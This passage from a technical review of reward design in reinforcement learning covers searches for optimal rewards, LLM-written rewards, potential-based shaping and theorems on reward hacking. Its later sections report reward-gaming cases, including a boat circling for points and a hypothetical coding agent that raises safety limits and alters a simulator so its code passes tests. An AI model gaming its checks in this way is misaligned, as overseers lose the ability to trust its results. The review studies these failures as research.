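This guarantee does not ensure that any candidate beats fitness. It covers only the average over the chosen environments, so the winning candidate may do worse than fitness in some of them, or in new ones. It also applies to the true averages, while a real search has only estimates from a limited number of lives, and among thousands of candidates some will score well by luck. Singh and colleagues therefore claim to find good reward functions, not necessarily the best ones.

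### Why an agent came to like opening boxes

Their first experiment uses a 6-by-6 grid, divided by barriers into four rooms. Two of the four corners each hold a box, so there are six possible environments. The agent can move, open a box or eat. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, during which the agent can eat, and then the food escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 at each step, with new food inside. The agent is satiated for one step after eating and hungry the rest of the time. Fitness is the amount of food the agent eats in its life.

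Each candidate reward function assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and the state of the boxes. The number does not depend on the agent's location, so the function cannot reward the agent for being in a particular corner. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 of these functions and averaged each one's results over 200 sampled environments. That makes 10.8 million lives, not counting the different learning and exploration rates they tried with each function.

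They ran the search under two conditions. In the constant condition, a life lasts 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contain food. In the step condition, a life lasts 20,000 steps and there is no food at all in the first half. These were the winning rewards:

| State of the agent and boxes | Constant condition | Step condition |
|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open and one closed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
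| Hungry, one half-open and one open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open and one closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

In both conditions, a hungry agent gets a higher reward for opening a box than for anything else it can do without eating. That reward is positive in the constant condition and only a smaller penalty in the step condition, but the effect is the same because the agent learns from the difference between rewards.

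The benefit of such a reward is easiest to see in the step condition. An agent rewarded only for eating receives the same number at every step for the first 10,000 steps, so it can't learn anything about the boxes from its rewards. Under the winning reward function, the agent spends this time finding the boxes and learning the quickest way between them, so when food appears, it already knows how to get it. The function rewards opening boxes because that is useful in all six environments, and leaves the agent to learn which corners they are in.

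The winning agent also runs back and forth between the boxes to eat, while an agent with the best fitness-based reward mostly waits beside one box until it closes. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and the trip to the other box is usually shorter, so running between them gets the agent more food.

Agents with some of the other candidate reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but ate less, because they did not stop to eat after opening a box. The reward for play therefore has to be large enough to keep the agent practising and small enough that food remains more attractive.

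A fitness-based reward only has to be higher when the agent is satiated than when it is hungry, so Singh and colleagues searched for the best pair of values to make the comparison fair. The best pairs included a small penalty for being hungry. Since the agent's estimates start near zero, this penalty makes whatever it has tried look worse than what it has not, and so it explores. A fitness-based reward of zero for hungry steps did much worse than the best reward function overall. Part of the benefit of tuning a reward function can therefore come from a quirk of the learning method, with no change in the goal.

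### When the best reward reverses the designer's preference

In the boxes experiment, the best reward function still gives eating the highest reward, as the designer would wish. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) describes a case in which the best reward function reverses the designer's ranking of outcomes. The agent lives on another 6 by 6 grid, with a supply of worms in one corner and a supply of fish in another. Eating a worm adds 0.04 to fitness and eating a fish adds 1. But to catch a fish, the agent has to carry a worm to the fish's corner without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn.

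Sorg varied the length of the agent's life from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and searched for the best reward function at each length. For lives shorter than 12,000 steps, the best function gave a small reward for worms and none for fish. For lives between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it gave a large reward for worms and penalized fish, although a fish is worth 25 times as much to the designer. The agent could have learned to fish in that time, but it would have had too few steps left to make up for the worms it missed. From 26,000 steps on, the best function gave a large reward for fish and penalized worms, so that the agent would not eat its bait.

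An agent with the best fitness-based reward switched to fishing only when its lifetime was about 40,000 steps or longer. In lifetimes between 26,000 and 40,000 steps, it kept eating worms even though it could have been taught to fish.

These reward functions depend heavily on the lifespan Sorg selected them for. An agent with the reward for a 25,000-step life quickly learns to eat worms and keeps eating them, but an agent that learned to fish overtakes it soon afterwards. If the designer misjudges how long the agent will run, a plain reward for fitness might be safer. The best reward also depends on the agent's other settings, such as how often it acts at random. More random actions make it harder to carry a worm across the grid uneaten, and the agent must live longer before fishing is worth rewarding.

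### Making up for a poor memory

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, looked at several limits on an agent other than a short life. In one experiment, a simulated bird lives in a 3-by-3 grid whose squares form three dead-end corridors. A worm is at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see the worm only when they are on the same square.

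The bird builds a model of the world from experience and uses it to plan as far ahead as necessary. But the model uses only what the bird can currently observe, so it keeps no record of which corridors the bird has just checked. Once the bird has found a worm somewhere, the model keeps predicting that there may be one there. A bird rewarded only for eating tends to search the same place again and again.

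Sorg and colleagues searched for the best mixture of two rewards, one for eating and one for doing something the bird has not done recently. The winner was

$$r = 0.147\,e + 0.989\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where $e$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action after one step earns no bonus, repeating it after two steps earns half the bonus, and repeating it after 100 steps earns nearly all of it. A worm is worth only about 15 per cent as much as a move the bird has not made for 100 steps.

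| Bird | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a reward only for eating | 0.0000086 | About 2 |
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | About 1,200 |
| Has the best reward found | 0.0745 | About 14,900 |
| Remembers which corridors it has checked | 0.1153 | About 23,100 |

The bird rewarded only for eating does about 700 times worse than one that moves at random. The bird with the best reward found has the same poor model, but the bonus sends it through the corridors in turn, and it eats about 65 per cent as much as a bird that keeps track of where the worm might be. Singh and colleagues found the same order in shorter lives of 10,000 steps, in which the bird rewarded only for eating ate about 1 worm, the random bird about 61, and the bird with the best reward about 409.

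Unlike the economists' animals, which lack facts that their ancestors' experience could supply, the bird has seen everything it needs to know but cannot use it. The novelty bonus makes up for this without adding to the bird's memory.

Sorg and colleagues built these worlds to bring out particular weaknesses, so a designer can infer little from the size of the gains about what to expect elsewhere. They also tried a standard problem designed by others, in which a two-jointed robot arm has to swing its tip above a line. The usual reward is −1 for every step until it succeeds. The best reward they found was roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1, and it sped up learning at every level of detail in the agent's value estimates except the coarsest.

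### How the benefit changes as planning improves

In another experiment, the bird can always see the worm but can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Sorg and colleagues varied this limit from 0 to 9 steps and searched for the best reward at each limit. The bird never needs to plan more than 8 steps ahead in this world.

At a planning depth of 0, the bird moves at random, so the reward makes no difference. At a depth of 8 or more, a reward for eating alone produces the best possible behaviour. At depths in between, a bird far from the worm can't find a plan that leads to food. If it is rewarded only for eating, it has no reason to prefer any move, so it wanders. The bonus for novelty makes it explore systematically until the worm comes within range. In some cases the bonus helped at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

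From this, Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a separate reward function. Sorg's thesis treats this as a fact. Suppose the designer could build any agent, including one that used every past observation perfectly. The best agent that pursues fitness would already behave as well as any agent can, so a different goal could not improve its behaviour. Such an agent need not know everything. The bird that remembers where it has looked does not know where the worm is, but it reasons correctly about what it does not know. The designer could also put any useful knowledge directly into such an agent instead of conveying it through likes and dislikes.

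In the planning experiment, the benefit of a separate reward rises from zero before falling back to zero as the agent plans further ahead. A somewhat better planner may therefore gain more from the right substitute reward than a worse one does, so designers may not be able to move steadily towards rewarding the goal itself as agents become more capable. A planning depth of 8 is enough to remove the benefit only in a world of nine squares. Sorg notes that the real world is too large for an agent to model or learn exactly, so the benefit may never vanish for any agent that people can build.

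### Does a reward work in a new place?

If a reward function makes up for a weakness in the agent, it should help wherever that weakness matters. Sorg and colleagues tested this with two worlds where the bird's model is wrong in different ways. One contains a dark room of two squares that the bird cannot tell apart. A bird rewarded only for eating keeps entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The second world has a powerful fan, which the bird keeps trying to push past even though walking around it would be quicker.

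The best reward function in each world combined a large penalty for going where the model makes errors with smaller rewards for eating and for trying unfamiliar actions. These reward functions raised the number of worms per step from 0.0138 to 0.0895 in the dark-room world and from 0.0335 to 0.0806 in the windy world. When the researchers swapped the two functions, the birds did about as well, with 0.0896 in the dark-room world and 0.0782 in the windy one. A version with rounded numbers also worked in both worlds.

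This is good transfer, though between two small worlds that share a layout and a kind of trap. The reward also makes the bird avoid the dark room permanently. A bird with a better model could learn to walk through the room, and the penalty might hold that bird back.

Sorg gives a general reason to expect some transfer to new environments. A reward function affects behaviour only through planning or learning, so the agent can adapt its behaviour to each environment, which a fixed list of actions would not allow. But a reward function can also be so detailed that it amounts to a list of actions. For example, it might give 0 for one prescribed move in each situation and −1 for every other move. An agent would then follow the prescribed moves whatever its model of the world, and the reward would be useless in a maze of a different shape. How well a found reward transfers therefore depends on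 what the designer allowed into the set $R$. Rewarding the agent for doing what it has not done lately can work in many mazes, unlike rewarding it for turning left at the third square.

### Faster searches

Trying every candidate reward function is feasible only for very small problems. A 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* does this with 312,130 reward functions, some of which include simulated pain, in each of two environments. It tests each function over 300 lives, or about 94 million lives per environment, to find which one leads an agent to spend the most time at its food.

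It takes less computation to start with one reward function and improve it gradually. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) describes a program that does this during a single life of the agent. The program calculates how a small change to each number in the reward function would change the agent's plans. When the agent's actions increase fitness, the program adjusts the numbers to make similar actions more likely. Because the reward function changes during the agent's life, the outer search and the inner one are less clearly separate.

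Sorg's thesis reports tests of this method on a bird in the corridors, using a reward function with 324 adjustable numbers, far too many for an exhaustive search. Birds with short planning horizons approached the best possible performance within 5,000 steps. In another test, the bird's model left out the walls between the corridors. The method still found rewards that led to the best behaviour, but it took more than ten times as long, and birds that planned further ahead with the wrong model learned more slowly.

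The extra computation grows only in proportion to the number of adjustable values in the reward function, but Sorg says the thesis ignores the computation needed to find good rewards. Using that computing power for deeper planning or a better model might have helped more, and the thesis leaves that comparison to future work.

These agents planned with a model of the world. Most modern agents instead adjust their policy directly from experience, and Zheng, Oh and Singh, in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the approach to them. Let $\theta$ stand for the numbers that define the policy and $\eta$ for those that define an added reward. The agent first updates its policy from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, using the game's own score plus the added reward. The program then asks how a change in $\eta$ would have changed the score:

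$$\frac{\partial\,\text{score}}{\partial \eta} = \frac{\partial\,\text{score}}{\partial \theta'} \cdot \frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \eta}$$

It changes $\eta$ in whichever direction would have raised the score. The policy learns from both rewards, but the added reward is adjusted only according to its effect on the score.

Agents with the added reward beat ordinary agents on all 15 Atari video games tested, and by more than 10 per cent on nine of them, in runs of 50 million steps. However, Zheng and colleagues tried up to 24 combinations of settings for the added reward on each game and reported the best, while the ordinary agents kept their default settings. A second experiment, with simulated robots that received their normal reward only once every 20 steps, mostly avoids this problem because the researchers did not tune the settings for each task. The added reward improved performance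 on four of the five tasks and worsened it on the other. On three of the tasks, a robot that learned from the added reward alone did about as well as one that learned from both rewards.

In all this work the reward function is learned for one agent on one task. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), Zheng, Oh and colleagues returned to the original idea of a reward function that many agents use in turn. Each new agent starts from a random policy and lives for many episodes. In one of their worlds, an invisible goal stays in the same place for the 200 episodes of a life and moves before the next life begins. A good reward function should reward the agent for visiting new places until it finds the goal, and then for returning to the goal. To make this possible, the reward function takes as input the agent's whole history, including earlier episodes.

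A life can include thousands of policy updates, and tracing the effect of a reward through all of them would take too much computation, so the program traces a limited number and uses a learned estimate of the fitness still to come. Zheng and colleagues report that the resulting rewards also worked for other kinds of agents and when the effects of actions changed, whereas policies copied from one agent to another did not transfer well. However, a copied reward takes longer to help than a copied policy, because the agent must first learn from it.

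### Rewards that evolve in a population

A search can also train many agents at once and let the successful ones pass on their rewards, which is closer to how evolution works. Jaderberg and colleagues (2019), in *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*, trained a population of 30 agents to play capture the flag in a video game. Each agent had its own rewards for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. When an agent won too rarely, it copied the rewards of a better one, with random changes, so winning served as the fitness function. It also copied what the better agent had learned, which real offspring cannot do. The search took no more computation than training the population once, and the agents it produced beat strong human players.

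Kanagawa and Doya (2024) used no fitness score in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*. Their simulated animals need energy to survive and reproduce. The young inherit their parent's reward function with small mutations, then learn during their lives. Starting from random rewards, the populations evolved positive rewards for food. Some of their rewards for movement became slightly negative, which is sensible because moving uses energy, while others became strongly positive and made the animals more active than efficient foraging requires. The formula for the optimal reward function assumes that the search compares all candidates and keeps the best. Selection in a population doesn't compare them all, so some of the motives that evolve may be worse than others that were never tried.

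### Rewards written by language models

The methods above begin with random numbers or with a form that a researcher has chosen. A language model can propose more promising candidates because it can read a description of the task and write a reward function as a short program. In Eureka, a method from Ma and colleagues, the model also receives the results of training with its best candidate so far and uses them to write improved versions.

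*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) states the aim with nearly the same formula as Singh and colleagues. The one important change is that its fitness function scores the agent after training, while theirs scored the agent over its whole life. Mistakes the agent makes while learning therefore don't lower its fitness score. This suits a robot that trains in simulation before it is deployed, but it removes one of the reasons for a separate reward in the boxes experiment, where every step without food counted against the agent.

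These searches need far fewer candidates than the 54,000 of the boxes experiment, but each candidate takes much more computation to test. *MLREF* (2026) describes a search on 17 tasks in which simulated robots walk or handle objects. For each task, the method runs nine search rounds of three variants each and does this three times, for a total of 81 training runs. At 3,000 epochs (rounds of training) per run, the search uses 243,000 epochs, about twelve times the 20,000 needed to train one final robot with the winning reward. The researchers then check the winner by training five new robots from scratch on the same task. This is a sound test of whether the reward works reliably, but each new task gets a new search. *R²E* (2026) reports better results than earlier methods on 14 tasks from the same two collections. It divides reward writing among several specialized roles and shifts gradually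 from trying varied ideas to refining the best.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the work this search requires. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier methods for relying on human feedback or extensive search, which it attributes to treating each task as a single whole. It splits a task into short, simple steps so that the rewards are easier to write. *EvoNav* (2026), which designs rewards for robot navigation, starts with quick calculations that involve no training and saves full training for a few rounds at the end. Because the early stages use a stand-in for fitness, they may discard a reward function that would have trained an excellent robot.

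The same approach can produce rewards for training language models. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one language model writes 50 reward functions, in five rounds of ten, for training another to answer questions. The search takes about 40 hours on a single graphics card, which is little computing by current standards. After each round, the program ranks the candidates by how well the trained models do on the test set, and uses the rankings to guide the next round. Because the test questions help choose the winning reward function, a high score on them is weak evidence that it would help with new questions.

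Any search can only be as good as its fitness function. Sorg assumes that designers know what they want and can express it as a score, but uses the example of a self-driving car to show that they often cannot. The designer rewards the car for reaching its destination and penalizes crashes, then finds that it drives on the hard shoulder because nobody thought to rule this out. If the fitness function has the same omission, the search will favour whichever reward function gets the car to its destination fastest, even if it teaches the car to use the shoulder.

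## When a substitute reward keeps the goal and when it can be gamed

Searching for a reward function takes a lot of computing, and any mistake in the fitness function carries over to the result. A designer who can already compute fitness might prefer to skip the search and use fitness as the reward.

### Rewarding agents for copies of their genes

In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) wrote a fixed reward function for evolution's own measure of success, the survival and copying of genes. They wanted to save computation and to avoid a reward function that has to keep changing. When many agents learn in the same world, behaviour that leads to offspring today may fail tomorrow because the competitors have changed. The optimal reward function then changes too, but the survival and copying of genes still counts as success.

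Each simulated agent carries a list of genes, and the kinship $k(i,j)$ between two agents is the share of positions at which their genes match. At every step of its life, agent $i$ receives

$$r_i = \sum_j k(i,j)$$

where the sum covers all living agents, including $i$ itself. An agent with two exact copies and four relatives that share half its genes receives 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. At its last step it receives the discounted total of this count for all the time after its death, so it benefits from leaving its family in a good position. Computing that payment exactly would mean running the simulation on. In a world with room for 100 agents and $\gamma = 0.9$, it takes 88 more steps to get within 0.1 of the right figure. Abrantes and colleagues instead estimated it from the value functions of the surviving relatives.

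The agents live on a 50-by-50 grid, where they gather food, attack their neighbours and reproduce once they have stored enough food. In one version, offspring are exact copies of their parent, so two agents share either all their genes or none. In the other, each of two parents passes on half of the child's 32 genes.

In the version with exact copies, the agents went through four stages. They first learned to survive, and attacked everyone they met. They then gathered enough food to reproduce, and killed many of their relatives as crowding increased. Next they learned to spare relatives. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on their stored food. The reward function had no term for sparing relatives or for cannibalism. When the researchers blocked attacks within one family at the last stage, that family ended up smaller.

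The agents also did better than agents from a standard evolutionary algorithm, which selects whole policies without using what happens at each step within a life. When the best families of both kinds shared a world, those from the evolutionary algorithm soon died out. This is evidence that learning from a fitness reward can beat selecting policies, at least against an algorithm that was not designed for competitors that also learn. It doesn't show whether another reward function would have worked better.

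Abrantes and colleagues sometimes used a substitute reward themselves. A family that gathers food badly takes a while to starve, so its mistakes take time to affect the count of living relatives. To speed up training, they rewarded agents for the food their relatives collected, weighted by kinship. Their main account of the four stages comes from a run with this reward. The same stages appeared with the original reward, but progress was slower and less steady.

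The kinship reward also depends on a simulator that can read every genome and count every relative, living and unborn. The agents could see how closely they were related to their neighbours and how large their family was. Animals lack this information, which is why they were given other desires in the economists' models.

Even with full information, a designer has to decide which number to use as fitness. Suppose that in each generation a family takes a gamble that is equally likely to triple its size or wipe it out. Its expected size grows by half every generation, but it will almost certainly die out. Abrantes and colleagues propose rewarding the logarithm of the family's growth in such cases in future.

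### Whether one number can express a goal

Everything so far assumes that a single number can stand for the goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis makes this a general claim: any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of one number that the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out which goals this is true of. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, and of lotteries between histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express the ranking if and only if it satisfies five axioms. The first four are the usual axioms of expected utility:

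- For any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- If A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth axiom requires that putting the same experience $t$ before two different histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. The value of $t$ followed by a history $h$ is then $r(t) + \gamma(t)u(h)$, which is the usual discounted sum except that the discount may vary with $t$.

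Goals with a constraint can break the third axiom. Suppose the designer of a robot taxi wants as many trips as possible, as long as the average safety score is at least zero. Plan A gives 1 trip and a score of 0, plan B gives 3 trips and a score of −1, and plan C gives no trips and a score of 1. A is better than B because B breaks the rule. But a coin toss between A and C averages half a trip and a score of 0.5, while a coin toss between B and C averages one and a half trips and a score of 0. Both coin tosses obey the rule, so the one with B is better because it averages more trips, even though B alone is worse than A.

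Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that agents should receive a separate reward for each objective. One of their reasons is that a weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose three policies score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 on two objectives. Whatever the weights, one of the extreme policies has a weighted average of at least 5, while the balanced policy has 4, so the agent never chooses the balanced one. A designer who cares most about the worse of the two scores would prefer the balanced policy.

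This is a good argument against fixed weights, but a single number could still work. Bowling and colleagues point out that if a goal satisfies the first four axioms, the reward for each step can be the change in the value of the whole history. For the designer who cares about the worse score, that is the change in the lower of the two running totals. The agent would have to keep track of both totals, since the latest step alone does not determine the reward.

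Vamplew and colleagues also note that no single number can represent strict priorities, where any gain on one objective outweighs every gain on another. But few designers want strict priorities. A car that put safety strictly before travel time would never drive, because every trip carries some risk.

I find their practical reasons more convincing than their argument from biology, which is that hunger, thirst and pain have separate systems whose relative importance changes with the state of the body. A single reward that takes the body's state as an input could change in the same way.

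An agent that learns about each objective separately can change its behaviour immediately when the designer's priorities change, and people can check which trade-off it made. Most people also find it easier to list the things they care about than to write one formula that balances them.

### A progress bonus that cannot be farmed

A correct reward for the goal may come too rarely for an agent to learn from. So designers often add a bonus for progress, called reward shaping, but agents often find a way to collect the bonus forever. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, gives the example of a robot that is rewarded for each mess it cleans up and so makes new messes. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, mention a boat in a racing game that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race.

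Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a bonus without this weakness in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. On moving from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives the bonus

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of its ordinary reward. Over $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

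$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to nothing if the agent goes on forever, and it is zero if the task ends in a state with a potential of zero. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gets the same total bonus, so the best policy stays the best.

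Suppose a monkey is two steps from a fig tree. Reaching the tree gives a reward of 3 and ends the task, and $\gamma = 0.9$. An ordinary progress bonus gives 1 for each step towards the tree and nothing for a step away. A potential-based bonus can use minus the distance to the tree as the potential, which is −2 at the start, −1 after one step and 0 at the tree. The first step forward then gives $0.9 \times (-1) + 2 = 1.1$, and stepping back to the start gives $0.9 \times (-2) + 1 = -0.8$.

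| What the monkey does | Reward for figs | Ordinary bonus | Total | Potential-based bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the tree | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 2 | 4.7 |
| Steps forward and back forever | 0 | 5.26 | 5.26 | 2 | 2 |
| Stays where it is | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The monkey gets the most reward from the ordinary bonus by pacing back and forth and never reaching the figs, but with the potential-based bonus, pacing gives it no more reward than standing still. The potential-based bonus still helps the monkey learn, because its first step towards the tree immediately gives a reward of 1.1, while staying put gives only 0.2.

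Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any bonus that depends on states and actions but lacks this form changes the best policy in some environment. A designer who knows nothing about the environment therefore has to use this form to be sure of keeping the best policy unchanged.

The guarantee applies to the best policy, not to the policy a limited agent will find in the time it has. Sorg's short-lived agent did best with a reward that penalized fish, and no potential-based bonus could have reversed the designer's ranking in that way. The bonus also preserves any mistake in the original reward. Lehman recounts that when the researcher Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for moving forward, the early winners were tall, rigid bodies that fell over. With a bonus that left the best policy unchanged, those creatures would still have won.

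### When a better proxy score means a worse result

Most proxies change the ranking of at least some policies. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy can differ from the true reward and still be safe to increase. Suppose an agent can follow any of three policies, and the true value of each is how well it serves the designer's objective.

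| Policy | True value | Proxy | Coarser proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Moving from A to B or C improves both the true value and the proxy. But an agent that moves from C to B raises its proxy value from 2 to 3 while its true value falls from 3 to 2. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if any such pair of policies exists, that is, if

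$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are a policy's expected total rewards under each function. The coarser proxy in the last column is unhackable. It treats B and C as equal, so the agent might settle for B, but no increase in this proxy ever lowers the true value.

The coarser proxy is no longer safe if the agent can also choose at random. Suppose the agent follows C with probability 0.6 and A with probability 0.4. Its true value is 2.2 and its proxy value is 1.6. Switching to B raises the proxy value to 2 but lowers the true value to 2.

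The main theorem generalizes this. It assumes a finite number of states (all reachable) and actions (at least two), and rewards that depend only on the current step. The set of policies must contain an open set, meaning it includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to it. If two reward functions are unhackable on this set, and neither gives every policy in the set the same value, then they must rank those policies in exactly the same order.

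The proof depends on the fact that a policy's value is a sum over states and actions, in which each reward is multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy earns it. If two reward functions rank policies differently, some small change in these visit counts will raise one sum and lower the other. An open set of policies allows small changes in every direction, including this one. Ruling out bad policies does not prevent this, because the set of policies within a small margin of the best also contains an open set, as does the set of nearly deterministic policies that still occasionally act at random.

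For a finite set of policies, however, such as all the deterministic ones, Skalse and colleagues proved that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that their proof requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward function can only rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order or as all equal.

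The same paper finds a similar problem in agents that plan with a model of the world. Even if the reward matches the goal exactly, an error in the model can make a worse policy look better to the agent. This is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, and restricting the agent to a finite set does not always prevent it.

Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show which omissions are harmless. The robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and each is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Treating rooms of different value as equal is also safe in some cases and not in others. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally never reverses the true order. If the last room is worth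 3 instead, the proxy ranks cleaning the other two higher, although together they are worth only 2.5.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. One reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no learning agent would come across it. The definition also counts policies that serve the designer well but score badly on the proxy, which an agent is unlikely to find by increasing the proxy. The theorem shows that designers can almost never rule out hacking by the choice of proxy alone, but experiments are needed to measure how often it happens. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

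Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan set a more practical standard in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. An agent hacks the proxy if optimizing it leads to less true reward than the base policy earns. By this standard, an agent that starts at C in the table and ends at B has hacked the proxy, while one that starts at A and ends at B has not, although it missed a better policy.

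### Objectives that leave something out

The harm a proxy does depends partly on how much the agent can take from the things the proxy omits. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world of limited resources in which people care about several things and the agent's objective includes only some of them. They give necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimizing any such objective indefinitely drives people's overall utility arbitrarily low. According to Skalse and colleagues, the result applies where each further unit of a good is worth less and requires giving up more of the others.

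For example, suppose a machine divides 10 units of water between a farm and a village. The value to people is $\ln(\text{farm}) + \ln(\text{village})$, but the machine's reward depends only on how much water the farm gets.

| Water for the farm | Water for the village | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

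At first the machine makes people better off, because the farm was short of water. Beyond the halfway point it takes water that the village needs more than the farm does, and the loss grows without limit as the village's share approaches zero. Someone who checked only the early results would conclude that the reward was good.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that outcomes can improve if the reward function refers to everything in the state of the world, or if people update the objective as they see the results. In the example, the owner could start rewarding the machine for the village's water once the village ran short. This works only if the owner notices in time and the machine accepts the change.

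### Why greater ability can turn a flaw into a catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider what happens when a very capable agent optimizes a fixed proxy. They study objectives that depend only on outcomes, which they call consequentialist. Training an agent to imitate people's actions is an alternative, but it could not teach the agent to do what nobody knows how to do.

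Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two robots. One has random settings, so it falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but does little harm. The other is superintelligent but has a random reward function, and it might rearrange the world into something that no person would want. They call a result catastrophic if its expected true reward is below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between the results of these two robots, so an agent has to be competent to cause a catastrophe.

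Their first theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain to stay above the threshold:

$$I \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\big)$$

Here $p$ is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimizes the best reward function that contains no information about what people want. $D$ measures how different two probabilities are, and is large when the second is close to zero. Roughly, $D$ reflects the information needed to identify one safe outcome, and $1/p$ reflects the number of safe outcomes the agent needs on its list, since most will turn out to be impossible.

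The theorem assumes that the agent knows its environment and optimizes the proxy fully, and that nobody changes the proxy later. It also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, follow the same distribution, and are unrelated to what the agent can bring about, so knowing that one outcome is bad gives no information about a very similar one. A second theorem relaxes this by letting outcomes in the same group share a reward, but rewards are still independent between groups.

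Whether it is practical to supply the required information depends on the numbers. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001 and $p$ is one in a million. $D$ is then about 4 bits, and the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues, however, suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of outcomes. For $D$ to reach a terabyte at this threshold, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ would have to be about $1/2^{16\text{ trillion}}$. The argument is therefore only as strong as the claim that acceptable outcomes are that rare and that knowing about some of them reveals so little about the rest.

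In one example, an electricity company rewards a coding agent for reducing power cuts and passing simulated safety tests. Most power cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading exceeds its limit, so the agent raises the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The company could forbid these tricks once it knew about them, but it would have to anticipate any new ones before the agent found them.

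Marklund and colleagues also prove that a limited agent can benefit from a poor proxy. They limit the agent with a penalty for moving away from a harmless starting policy. If some harmless policies are better than others, then however little information the designer can provide, some combination of proxy and penalty strength lets the agent do better than the starting policy. The theorem does not give a method for finding the right strength. Developers already limit optimization in similar ways, by keeping a model close to its earlier version or by stopping training early, and they give up some of the possible benefit.

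### Treating a written reward as evidence

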